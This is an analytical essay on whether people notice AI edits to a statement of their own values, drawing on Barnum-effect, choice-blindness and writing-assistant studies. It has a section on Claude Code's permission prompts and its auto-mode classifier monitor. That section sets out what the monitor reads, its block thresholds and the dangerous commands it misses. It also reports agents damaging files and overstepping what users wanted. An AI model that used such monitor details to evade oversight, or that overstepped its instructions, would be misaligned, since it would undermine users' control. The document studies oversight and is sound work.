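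High agreement is also easier to get than it looks. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) described giving a personality test to his introductory psychology class, which had 39 students according to a Colby College blog. A week later he gave each student a supposed sketch of their personality. All the sketches were identical, and most of the text came from a newsstand astrology book. Dickson and Kelly, in their review *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment*, report that the students gave the sketch an average accuracy rating of 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 5. Only five students rated it below 4. Teaching slides from the University of Western Ontario give an average of 4.2 for replications from the 1970s and 1980s.

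Students read in the sketch that some of their aspirations were rather unrealistic, which is true of nearly everyone, and that they were sociable at some times and reserved at others, which could hardly be false. Forer compares such statements to observing that an animal has two eyes, which doesn't help tell vertebrates apart because they all have two. Psychologists call people's readiness to accept general statements as descriptions of themselves the Forer effect or the Barnum effect.

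By these figures, 34 of Forer's 39 students (87%) rated an identical text 4 or higher. The values cards, which came from individual interviews, reached 89.1%. The scales and questions differ, so the two numbers are close partly by luck, but a generic text can evidently reach a similar percentage without any interview.

Machine-written text seems to benefit in the same way. *Personal Validation Effect in LLM Use*, a chapter of *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), reports that people found fictitious AI predictions more valid, personalised, reliable and useful when the predictions were positive. Values cards are flattering by design, since they list only what a person cherishes. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) examines people on Chinese social media who use chatbots for fortune-telling. Many of those who took a clear position called the chatbot DeepSeek highly accurate, sometimes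 "scarily" so. The study attributes this largely to the Barnum effect and to selective memory, in which users remember a correct guess, such as a childhood change of school, and forget the wrong ones. People are also more likely to post about hits than misses, so these posts overstate how impressed the average user was.

Only Ines can validate a statement of her values, so her agreement has to count as some evidence. *The Barnum Effect*, a teaching page from Cal State Fullerton, concludes that "Self-validation is no validation," which is good advice about psychics but goes too far for values. The problem is to ask for her agreement through a test she could fail.

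The trial gives some evidence of how generic the cards were. Before showing someone a new card, the software looked for an existing card with the same meaning and, if it found one, showed that instead. Some participants therefore reviewed a card written from another person's interview. When the researchers later checked these matches with participants, 95% felt well represented.

In another step, participants saw a mixture of cards written for their chosen question and for the other two, and picked those they thought would be wise to apply to their own question. They picked 38.2% of the cards written for their own question and 38.3% of the others. The researchers take this as evidence that values carry over to new situations. That may be right, but cards broad enough to suit any question would produce the same result. The software also selected the cards partly for their similarity to the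 participant's own, which makes the result harder to interpret.

### Testing a card against other people's cards

Ines might like a card because it fits her or because it is well written and kind. A single rating can't separate these reasons. To separate them, a researcher could mix her card with four that the same model wrote for other people, leave all five unlabelled, and ask her to rate each one and say which is hers.

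If she rates her own card 4.5 out of 5 and the other four cards average 4.2, most of her rating is for fluency and only 0.3 points reflect fit. If the other four average 2, her card reflects something specific to her. A second measure is whether she can guess which card is hers. Among 100 people who couldn't tell the cards apart, about 20 would pick their own by chance.

The other cards should come from interviews about the same dilemma, or she will recognise hers by its topic, and they should be as long and as flattering as hers. The researcher should remove names and any phrases she might remember typing. It would also help to include a slightly weakened version of her own card, such as one with "when work allows" added to one line. People may find it easy to reject a stranger's card but much harder to reject a weakened version of their own, which is what a bad edit will usually produce.

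Yun and colleagues ran a similar comparison with written answers instead of cards. For each of 20 participants, a model answered five questions in four ways: using the person's month of chats, using their questionnaire scores, as an impersonal baseline, and as a persona with opposite values. Participants rated the answers from 1 to 6 for how much they were "like me", without knowing which was which. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the ratings were 77 for the chat-based answers, 73 for the questionnaire-based answers, 51 for the baseline and 35 for the opposite persona.

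The chats therefore account for 26 of the 77 points, since an answer could earn the rest with no knowledge of the person. That gain is good evidence of fit. The gap between the chat-based and opposite answers was widest on questions that participants had written themselves, such as "What does love mean to you?" Some people rated both answers highly because each described a different side of them. The sample was small and everyone in it was in their twenties, so the exact numbers may not hold for others, but the method would be easy to apply to values cards.

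A poor result on this test wouldn't always count against a card. If Ines's neighbour also keeps Sundays for her family, the neighbour's card is true of Ines as well, and Ines would be right to rate it highly. The test measures how specific a card is to Ines, so she still has to judge whether it is true.

### Whether a draft changes the person who uses it

Experiments with writing assistants suggest that Ines's opinions may shift towards those in the draft as she reads it. So far, we have assumed that her values stay the same.

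Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested continuations whenever they paused, and they could accept its words one at a time with the tab key. The model had hidden instructions to argue to one group that social media is good and to the other that it is bad.

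People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. More importantly, the difference persisted in a survey after the task, where 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, against 35% of the unaided group. The survey shifts were about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction (0.22 and 0.19), which is small for any one person but noticeable across a population.

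Laziness explains only part of the effect on the writing. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and accepted only 11.5% of sentences whole. The assistant's slant also appeared in posts that people spent four to six minutes writing. Few participants noticed it. Among those who disagreed with the model, more than half called its suggestions balanced and reasonable, and 30% said they were not. Among those whose side the model took, 10% said they were not. If the same holds for values, Ines will be least likely to notice a slanted draft on the evening when the slant suits her.

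These results probably overstate the risk to a settled value. Jakesch and colleagues used a strongly slanted model on purpose and chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views. They surveyed people in the same session, so the results don't show how long the shift lasts. A draft is more likely to sway how Ines weighs a deadline against one particular Sunday than to change a settled value, and default wording may sway choices in medical forms in a similar way.

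Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues have since tested the effect on more serious subjects. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists the death penalty, standardised testing and votes for felons among them. Attitudes moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Scientific American reports that they moved even among people who used none of the suggested text. Ines could therefore reject her assistant's sentence about flexibility and still become a little more flexible, and the software would record only the refusal.

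The researchers also warned some people beforehand that the AI would be biased and told others afterwards that it had been, but in Naaman's words "nothing helped". Naaman also took part in the 2023 study, so the two studies are not independent.

Warnings do work in some other settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) describes three experiments in which people classified items with the help of a faulty model. In two, people who knew about the model's errors followed its bad advice less often. In the third, the warning did not stop people from following bad suggestions, but it reduced the bias in their later, independent decisions. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to persuade people of the consensus among economists over three rounds of conversation, and it was less persuasive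 when they perceived it as politically biased.

In both settings people had something to resist, because a classification can be wrong and an opponent in a debate is plainly trying to win. An autocomplete suggestion instead offers writers a way to finish their own sentence, and a warning doesn't help them tell which of their thoughts the suggestion has influenced. A proposed edit to a values statement is more like autocomplete, so a line such as "AI-generated, please check carefully" will probably do little.

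*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people who write with an AI shift from retrieving ideas from their own memory to evaluating and elaborating on what the AI presents. That shift is acceptable for most emails, but much of the purpose of writing a values statement is to retrieve those ideas. Starting from an empty page, Ines has to think back over actual Sundays, including the ones she regrets, whereas starting from the assistant's sentence, she only has to decide whether it sounds all right.

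Drafts also affect what people say about authorship. In what Draxler and colleagues called the "AI ghostwriter effect", people don't feel that they own a text a model wrote for them, yet present themselves as its author. This differs from the memory errors that Zindulka and colleagues found, because these people may know where the words came from. This is another reason for the software to record authorship itself instead of asking Ines. It could then ask her whether the sentence feels like hers.

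### An adviser that argues

Many people can't say what they value until someone helps them, and a ban on machine drafts would leave them with a vaguer statement or none. Participants in the values-card trial reported leaving with a better idea of what was important to them. Some participants in Yun and colleagues' study said the model had made connections about their lives that they hadn't made themselves. Influence is also not a fault in itself. Lang (2025) points out in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* that an adviser that left its user entirely unaffected would be useless.

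Lang, a philosopher at Oxford, writes about AI advisers that help people live by their own values. Such an adviser keeps one model of who the user is now and another of who they want to be, and gives advice meant to narrow the gap. Sooner or later the user will reject some of that advice as not reflecting their values. The adviser can then "drop anchor" and hold to the values the user started with, but if it always does this, it will miss real changes of mind. It can instead "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever values the user now professes, but if it always does that, it will help people excuse their lapses. Lang calls the difficulty of choosing between these options the Anchoring Problem.

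Lang gives three possible explanations for the user's objection: the adviser misunderstood the user from the start, the user has changed, or the user still holds the value but denies it because it has become hard to live by. These resemble the three readings of Ines's twelve working Sundays. The first two are fairly easy to tell apart by asking, since "I never meant that as a rule" suggests a misunderstanding and "I no longer feel that way" suggests a change. The third is harder to identify because people who are denying a value say the same things, either insincerely or because they are mistaken about themselves.

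Lang's answer is "co-reasoning", a continuing argument in which the adviser and the user must both give reasons. The adviser might ask Ines whether she ever held the Sunday rule, what she felt when she opened her laptop, and whether she had kept the rule before when it was hard. Feeling that she has betrayed herself is some evidence of a lapse, while finding the old rule foreign is some evidence of a real change. An abrupt and important change with little apparent motive needs a stronger case than a small one with a clear motive. Ines has to justify only the claim that she now holds the new value, not the value itself. If the discussion settles nothing, the adviser leaves its models unchanged.

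This would have helped the woman with the "Religious Adherence" card. GPT-4 responded to her objection by narrowing the question until she said yes. A co-reasoning adviser would have had to treat the objection as information and either change the card or explain why not. It also gives the right default for Ines, which is to keep her old sentence until someone makes a case against it, because that is the one she thought about and wrote down. Lang mostly discusses changes that the user announces, but when the assistant proposes the change, it should bear a heavier burden of proof, and twelve conversations from a work tool are weak evidence.

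An adviser that won't accept a revision unless the person argues for it favours people who argue well, and Lang leaves open how to design one for people with little self-insight or limited capacity for long debate. For a values statement, Ines should probably be able to overrule the adviser without persuading it, with a note in the record that she did.

Lang also recognises an "interference problem", in which people may accept false claims about themselves because a machine seems to know them better than they do, and then come to fit the description. Lang suggests that by default the adviser should keep to formal text and to facts stated with as little bias as possible. That restriction is hard to reconcile with the adviser's job of confronting people about their failings. It may also be less protective than it sounds, since the writing assistants in these experiments shifted people's opinions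 with only plain text suggestions.

Nobody appears to have tested whether co-reasoning can distinguish a lapse from a change of heart. An early test could combine it with the order of steps that Yun and colleagues propose. Ines would write her own sentence about Sundays, the adviser would then raise the twelve conversations, and the software would keep both her first and last versions. The first version matters because the reasons she gives later are weaker evidence than they seem. In choice-blindness experiments, people fluently justify answers they never chose.

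## Choice-blindness experiments: people who defend views they never stated

Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden coined the term "choice blindness" after an experiment in which people failed to notice swapped photographs. They later produced the same effect with moral and political opinions. If software changed Ines's sentence about Sundays and showed her the result as her own, these experiments would be the best available guide to whether she would object.

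### Swapped photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, a copy of the rejected face lay hidden behind the chosen one. The experimenter slid the copy across the table while covering the real choice with a sleeve. The participant picked up the face they had just rejected and explained why they had chosen it.

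Participants objected on the spot to 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%. Including those who said afterwards that something had seemed wrong raised the figure to no more than 26%. People with unlimited time to choose noticed swaps somewhat more often than those with two or five seconds, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference.

Some participants explained their supposed choice by citing features that only the new face had, such as dark hair when they had picked the blonde. Others gave a reason that fitted only their real choice, such as praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as emotional, detailed and confident as the rest.

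### A survey that reversed its own answers

People may care little which of two strangers is prettier, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested choice blindness on moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They stopped 160 people in a park and gave each a clipboard with 12 statements to rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The rest rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether to forbid large-scale government surveillance of email meant to fight crime and terrorism.

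Some of the statements were printed on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page, covering statements with the opposite meaning. When a participant folded that page behind the clipboard to continue, stronger glue on the back of the clipboard pulled the slip off. When they turned back, the page read "permitted" where it had read "forbidden", but their rating was unchanged. The experimenter asked them to read three answers aloud, two of them reversed, and confirmed each one by asking "so you do agree that...?" before discussing their reasons.

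This resembles an edited values statement more closely than the photographs do, because the words change while the mark of agreement stays in place. Software does the same thing if it rewrites a line in a profile but leaves it marked as approved by the user.

Participants objected on the spot to 34% of the reversed principles and 49% of the reversed issues. A few more said in the interview afterwards that something had felt wrong. 69% of participants accepted at least one of their two reversals. Hardly anyone suspected that the sheet had been altered, and those who objected assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

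The researchers then removed any mention of the rating's direction from the transcripts and asked three people to judge where each speaker stood. For 53% of participants, all three raters agreed that the person had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. The strength of the arguments also matched the false answer, so someone whose reversed rating was mild argued mildly.

### An election form and a retest a week later

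Before Sweden's 2010 general election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues asked people to respond to 12 policy statements that divided the left and right coalitions (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). For 113 participants, the experimenter secretly filled in a second form that favoured the other side and stuck it over the original. Another 47 people kept their own answers. The false form changed 6.8 answers on average, each by about 36 mm on a 100 mm line. Participants explained about four of the changed answers and corrected 22% of those.

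The experimenter then added up the answers, and 92% of participants accepted a total that put them in the opposing camp. The sum was correct, so anyone who had accepted the individual answers had little reason to dispute it. An overview of a values statement can mislead in the same way if it accurately summarises lines that are wrong.

Participants marked their voting intention on another 100 mm line at the start and again at the end. Their marks moved an average of 15.9 mm towards the false result, compared with 1.7 mm in the control group (r = 0.35, a moderate effect). The study's best-known figure, that 48% were willing to consider switching coalitions, includes people who were undecided from the start. Only 10% crossed from one coalition to the other, and another 19% went from a definite preference to none. The researchers explained the trick at the end of the session, so the study cannot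 show whether the change would have lasted.

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues had 140 people recruited on the Lund campus rate political statements on a tablet. The software moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale. Half the participants only confirmed their answers aloud, while the other half also explained them, and everyone had a "change" button. The participants rated the same statements on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 232 people.

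Participants corrected about half of the altered answers. When they accepted one, their opinion a few minutes later had moved towards it by about 20 mm if they had only confirmed it and by about 30 mm if they had explained it. After a week, the shifts were about 10 mm and 20 mm. By then, participants' opinions were on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original answer for 41% of the accepted alterations in the first experiment and 47% in the second, compared with 12% and 17% for answers that the software had left alone.

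These numbers probably overstate the effect of a false record on the average person, because people tended to accept reversals of opinions they were less sure about. A fairer measure compares all altered answers, including the ones people corrected, with all unaltered ones. The shift on that measure was 12 or 13 mm after a few minutes and roughly 5 to 7 mm after a week.

The extra effect of explaining is also uncertain. People who had to explain corrected more of the false answers (about 55% against 45%), so the ones they let stand may have differed from the other group's to begin with. Across all altered answers, explaining added only about 3 mm, which was not statistically significant in either experiment.

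Lang's co-reasoning depends on asking for reasons, but these results suggest that this safeguard could backfire. Asking Ines to defend a line before telling her where it came from could strengthen her attachment to it. Even among participants who eventually corrected a false answer, those who had talked about it longer had drifted further towards it.

A participant in the study by Strandberg and colleagues remembered one opinion, saw a written record of another, and minutes later gave an answer roughly halfway between them. The researchers do not regard their participants as irrational, and the response is sensible if records are usually accurate. A false line in a values statement could therefore mislead its owner as well as the software that reads it. The researchers leave personal values for future work and cite evidence that values change slowly or not at all.

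### Fifty people and two hundred swapped answers

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested choice blindness in the kind of comparison task that companies use to train chatbots. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each picked the better of two chatbot answers in 20 trials. In four of those trials, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice. The page did not label the answer A or B or show the two answers side by side.

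Participants failed to report 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 people missed all four of theirs. One had picked an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed an answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

That case was not typical, since only 21% of the justifications drew on the swapped answer. Another 34.5% matched the answer the person had chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to match either (for example, "Good response. I like it"). The remaining 9% were detections, counted only if the participant said outright that the displayed answer was not their choice. Wu used language models to sort the justifications and then checked the results by hand. Nine people never objected during the task but described the swapping in a final questionnaire.

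Participants also had little reason to care which answer won. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Many choices were probably close to arbitrary, and people have little reason to mind when an arbitrary choice between two unfamiliar texts is reversed. The 91% is therefore a poor estimate of how often Ines would miss a change to a sentence she wrote about her own family.

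The study shows that labellers would be a poor safeguard if something else corrupted the record, not that 91% of training labels are wrong. Ordinary labelling software does not swap people's answers, but software routinely replaces text in an assistant's memory, so the finding matters more there. The usual tests may also miss the damage. When Wu deliberately reversed 10% of the labels used to train a scoring model, its accuracy on a standard test fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

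### Could another model catch the swap?

Ines might ask a second AI model to watch over her values statement. Wu ran a version of the experiment on fifteen language models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which are weaker than today's best. Each model compared 200 pairs of answers and gave its reasons. Wu then calmly told the model it had preferred the other answer and asked it to elaborate.

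Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false choice at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. The task was fairly easy because each model could reread its first reply in the conversation. When that reply contained only the letter of the chosen answer, without any reasons, four models did significantly worse. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%.

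Most models also changed their answers under pressure. In another condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly but told it that the other answer was much better and that it should reconsider. Among the thirteen models with valid results, the median model switched 91% of the time. A model that guards a values statement should therefore be given the earlier text and the reasons for it, and the assistant proposing the edit should not be able to argue with the guarding model.

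### Noticing and saying nothing

Participants may see the swap and not mention it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues tested this with an eye-tracker in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025). In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a screen. On eight trials, the screen then showed the rejected photograph for five seconds before they explained their choice.

Participants objected on the spot to 56% of the swaps. When the researchers later revealed the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs, they identified 84%, including over 80% of those they had let pass, and wrongly picked few others. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, had widened more at swapped photographs than at their own choices, even when they said nothing.

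Ten participants never objected, and nine of them later said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment. One had reacted with "Huh? I did not choose that" but still gave reasons for choosing the photograph. Most participants who objected only some of the time said they had blamed themselves for pressing the wrong key.

This is the most serious challenge to the Lund group's interpretation, but it doesn't show that people notice everything. After learning about the swaps, someone may work out which photograph they must have preferred, even if they noticed nothing at the time. The pupil data are evidence against this, but a widened pupil doesn't prove that the person knew what was wrong. A striking photograph is also easier to remember than a mark on a scale.

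The shifts that lasted a week don't settle whether the blindness was real. They seem to suggest it was, since people who knowingly play along have no obvious reason to change their minds. But Strandberg and colleagues cite older experiments in which people argued for a position they knew was not their own and still moved towards it.

The two explanations call for different remedies. Ines needs a clearer display if she overlooks a change, but if she sees it and assumes the assistant had a good reason, she needs to know that she may object.

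### Politeness and trust

Hall and colleagues tried to make it easy for participants in their moral survey to object. They said they had no agenda and would not judge anyone's opinions, and participants could correct an answer by claiming to have misread it. The final interview gave participants several chances to say they had noticed something. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the face study had confirmed that the effect was real and not caused by a fear of speaking up. Those interviews deserve less weight now that so many of the German participants have admitted noticing swaps they never mentioned.

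Trust in an experimenter who is physically present probably plays some part. *Magic on the Menu*, a review of magic with food and drink, notes that the original face trick works better with a live experimenter than on a computer screen. But Wu's participants saw only a web page, and they objected less often than those in any of the other studies. They may have trusted the page, or found the choices too trivial to dispute. They were also paid workers who needed high approval ratings to take part, which gave them a reason not to complain.

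### Strong views and failed replications

People notice more of the alterations when they feel strongly about the statement. In the first experiment by Strandberg and colleagues, average confidence was 70 out of 100 for the altered answers that people corrected and 56 for those they accepted, and the gap was wider in the second experiment. In the moral survey, people with more extreme ratings also caught more reversals, but they still missed 31% of reversals of answers at the ends of the scale.

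A person's general conviction is a much poorer guide. People who described their moral opinions as strong caught no more reversals in the moral survey than others, and neither political engagement nor certainty predicted corrections in the election study. If Ines says she knows her own mind, that tells us little about whether she would catch a change to one line. Asking how sure she is of each line when she writes it, and saving her answer with the text, would be more useful.

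*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* suggests that making a choice more personal does not reduce choice blindness. *Depolarizing American voters* found that Democrats and Republicans were equally susceptible to false feedback, which made them see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least temporarily.

Other teams have reproduced the basic effect, but its consequences are less reliable. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* repeated the political version in Argentina, in person and online, and found no change in voting intentions. Participants were less confident in altered answers even when they didn't object, which suggests that some sensed a problem. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) used faces in Singapore. According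 to Strandberg and colleagues, it found a shift in preferences at first but not a week later.

The small samples therefore leave more doubt about the size and duration of the effects than about their existence. Wu's 18 detections came from 11 people, so another group of 50 could give a noticeably different rate. The evidence for a shift that lasts a week comes mostly from young adults at one Swedish university, although the second experiment there reproduced the first.

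### How much silence proves

Ines learns little about whether a line is hers from the fact that she didn't object to it. For a rough calculation, suppose that people almost never object to their own words, and that they let 53% of false lines pass, as in the moral survey. A lack of objection is then about 1.9 times as likely for a true line as for a false one. If there was an 80% chance that the line was hers, her silence raises it to about 88%. With Wu's rate of 91%, it rises only to about 81%.

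A fluent justification adds little to this. In the face study, raters could not tell real explanations from false ones by their confidence or detail, and in Wu's study, length and timing did not distinguish them either. The content of a justification can be more useful than its fluency, since a third of the justifications in Wu's study matched the original choice. If Ines defends "flexible when work needs it" by saying that her children count on her every Sunday, her reason fits the old sentence, and someone should ask her about it.

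In these experiments, researchers falsely told people that an answer was already theirs. Even if Ines prefers the assistant's sentence, her agreement is not evidence that she wrote it.

### Displays that nobody tested

All of these studies displayed one version of the choice or answer and presented it as the participant's own.

| Study | People who saw altered choices | What they saw | Objected on the spot |
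|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | 120 | One photograph, handed over as their choice | 13% |
| Hall and colleagues, moral survey | 160 | A reversed statement with their original rating | 41% |
| Hall and colleagues, election study | 113 | A form with false answers | 22% |
| Strandberg and colleagues | 140 and 232 | A statement with a moved mark and a "change" button | 48% and 50% |
| Wu | 50 | One chatbot answer, labelled as their choice | 9% |
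| Grassi and colleagues, first experiment | 41 | One photograph, shown for five seconds | 56% |

The studies differ in too many ways for the table to show which display works best. None of the displays put the earlier version beside the new one, marked the changed words, or told people that a change had occurred, who had made it, when or why. Programmers have long used diffs to do some of this, but these experiments didn't test whether a diff would help someone reviewing a statement of values.

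Researchers also asked participants why they agreed with a statement, without asking whether it was still what they thought. An honest assistant would tell Ines that it wants to replace her sentence, a warning that no participant received. These results therefore apply most directly to software that silently revises a profile and later displays it as a description of the user. They apply less directly to a proposal that openly asks for approval, although writing assistants can shift opinions even when people know that a machine is making suggestions.

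In *Is the Emotional Dog Blind to Its Choices?*, participants judged whether various acts were wrong, then later reread some of the descriptions and were shown a false version of their answer. Half saw the false answer while rereading, and half saw it only afterwards, which gave them time to form a fresh reaction. The second group rejected the false answer no more often than the first. However, participants did not have to restate their view before seeing the answer, so the result doesn't show that Yun and colleagues' proposal to ask for the user's view first would fail.

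A direct test would ask people to write sentences about their own commitments. A week later, the researchers would weaken one sentence and randomly assign each person to see the new text alone, the new text with a notice that something had changed, or the old and new sentences side by side. They would ask everyone which lines they wanted to alter, so that nobody had to object unprompted. Some people would see an unchanged page, to measure how often each display causes false alarms. With about 100 people per group, the researchers would have a more than 80% chance of detecting a rise in corrections from 50% to 70%.

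## Permission prompts in Claude Code: what frequent approval requests do to review

In the choice-blindness experiments, nobody told people that their answers had changed. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, instead showed users each risky step before taking it and waited for permission. Ines would be in a similar position if an assistant asked her to approve every edit to her values statement. In August 2026 Anthropic dropped Claude Code's permission prompts as the default, partly because it believed many users had stopped reading them.

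### How the prompts worked

Claude Code carries out tasks on a programmer's computer. To fix a failing test, it might edit a file, install a missing package and run the test again. It asked for approval before modifying a file or running a command, so this job could produce three prompts. The user could allow the action, refuse it, or click "don't ask again".

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the decline in attention as approval requests repeat. This fatigue comes from the number of requests and could set in just as easily if a human colleague were sending them. Claude Code users were also open to automation bias, which comes from deferring to a machine.

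Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips all permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode. About half of those who used the command-line version had written standing rules about which commands Claude could run without asking. Such rules can permit more than the people who write them realise. For example, someone who allows every Python command to save a few clicks also lets Claude do anything a Python script can do, including deleting files.

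Even when users read the prompts, they often learned little from them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some overlap. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything. "Update your preference about Sundays?" would be just as uninformative for Ines.

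### Why Anthropic made automatic checking the default

In auto mode, which replaces manual prompts, software decides which actions need a check. Claude can read and search files freely, and can edit files inside the project because programmers keep earlier versions and can review the changes. Most other actions go to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks them. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. When it blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, manual prompts return.

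The classifier reads the user's messages and Claude's commands, but not Claude's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. When Anthropic included the explanations and the results of earlier commands, the classifier got worse at spotting actions that went beyond what the user wanted. That fits Wu's finding that language models readily abandon a correct choice under pressure.

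Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August. Safety was only one reason for the change. An agent that doesn't wait for approval can work for hours, and Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Anthropic therefore had a commercial interest in showing that the prompts did little good.

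Users approved 97% of permission prompts, but this doesn't prove that they were inattentive. If 99% of prompts are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 99% of them. An early version of the classifier allowed 99.6% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees, and boredom can't explain its high approval rate.

Claude sometimes presents a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently do push back when Claude asks about something larger. But some of the gap must come from differences in what they are asked to approve. A plan can be based on a misunderstanding of the whole task, while Claude usually requests permission for a command after the user has settled on an approach, so there is less to object to.

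*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, rather than preference or growing trust. Software that learned from Ines's clicks could easily mistake thirty accepted edits in a row for trust and stop requesting her approval, when she had only wanted to get back to work.

### One dangerous command per tester

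To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

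143 testers (13.6%) refused, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other two cells of this table follow from those figures.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
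| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have added little as a second check on the classifier, since they caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

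### How far the 13.6% can be trusted

Anthropic was testing its own product, which is a bigger concern than chance, since with this many testers the margin of error is only about two percentage points either way. It chose to compare the two on clearly dangerous commands, which its classifier is designed to block. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, an earlier version of the classifier missed 17%. Willison (2026), an independent developer, responded to Anthropic's blog post with one of the same name, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Willison accepts that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that automatic checking is better than constant prompts, but points to the 11% that the classifier let through and asks for more independent confirmation of its defences against attacks.

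The testers also had little to lose, because they worked in an environment built for the study, where any database they deleted would not have been real. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias in studies where experts did tasks that matched their real work. It suggests that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to review the machine's advice properly. But people who know that someone is assessing them may take more care than they would alone.

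Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, we can't tell whether everyone catches about one in seven or one person in seven catches every one and the rest catch none. Better prompts might help everybody in the first case, but in the second it might make more sense to find the vigilant people. The decline over a session is similarly hard to interpret because it comes from comparing different testers. Anthropic doesn't say whether the software chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already cleared 50 prompts may have been the ones who click fastest.

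Anthropic also does not report how often testers refused harmless commands. A tester who refused every command would have caught all the dangerous ones but been useless as a reviewer.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual prompts may have been doing riskier work.

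A survey from outside the company supports the general picture. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action this way, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were no more careful. Of these, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not heard of one. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which counts against the most likely explanation, that heavy users hear of more problems and also approve more actions.

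The survey relies on people's own accounts of their habits, and its sample does not represent all developers. Even so, the survey and Anthropic's figures together make it hard to believe that people carefully review a steady stream of prompts. The exact rate is less certain, and like the rates in the choice-blindness experiments, it doesn't predict how well Ines would review a text about her own family.

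### Automation bias in cockpits and clinics

Psychologists found similar lapses long before chatbots. In the classic experiment, published in 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students fly a simplified flight simulator. The students kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a waypoint. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong.

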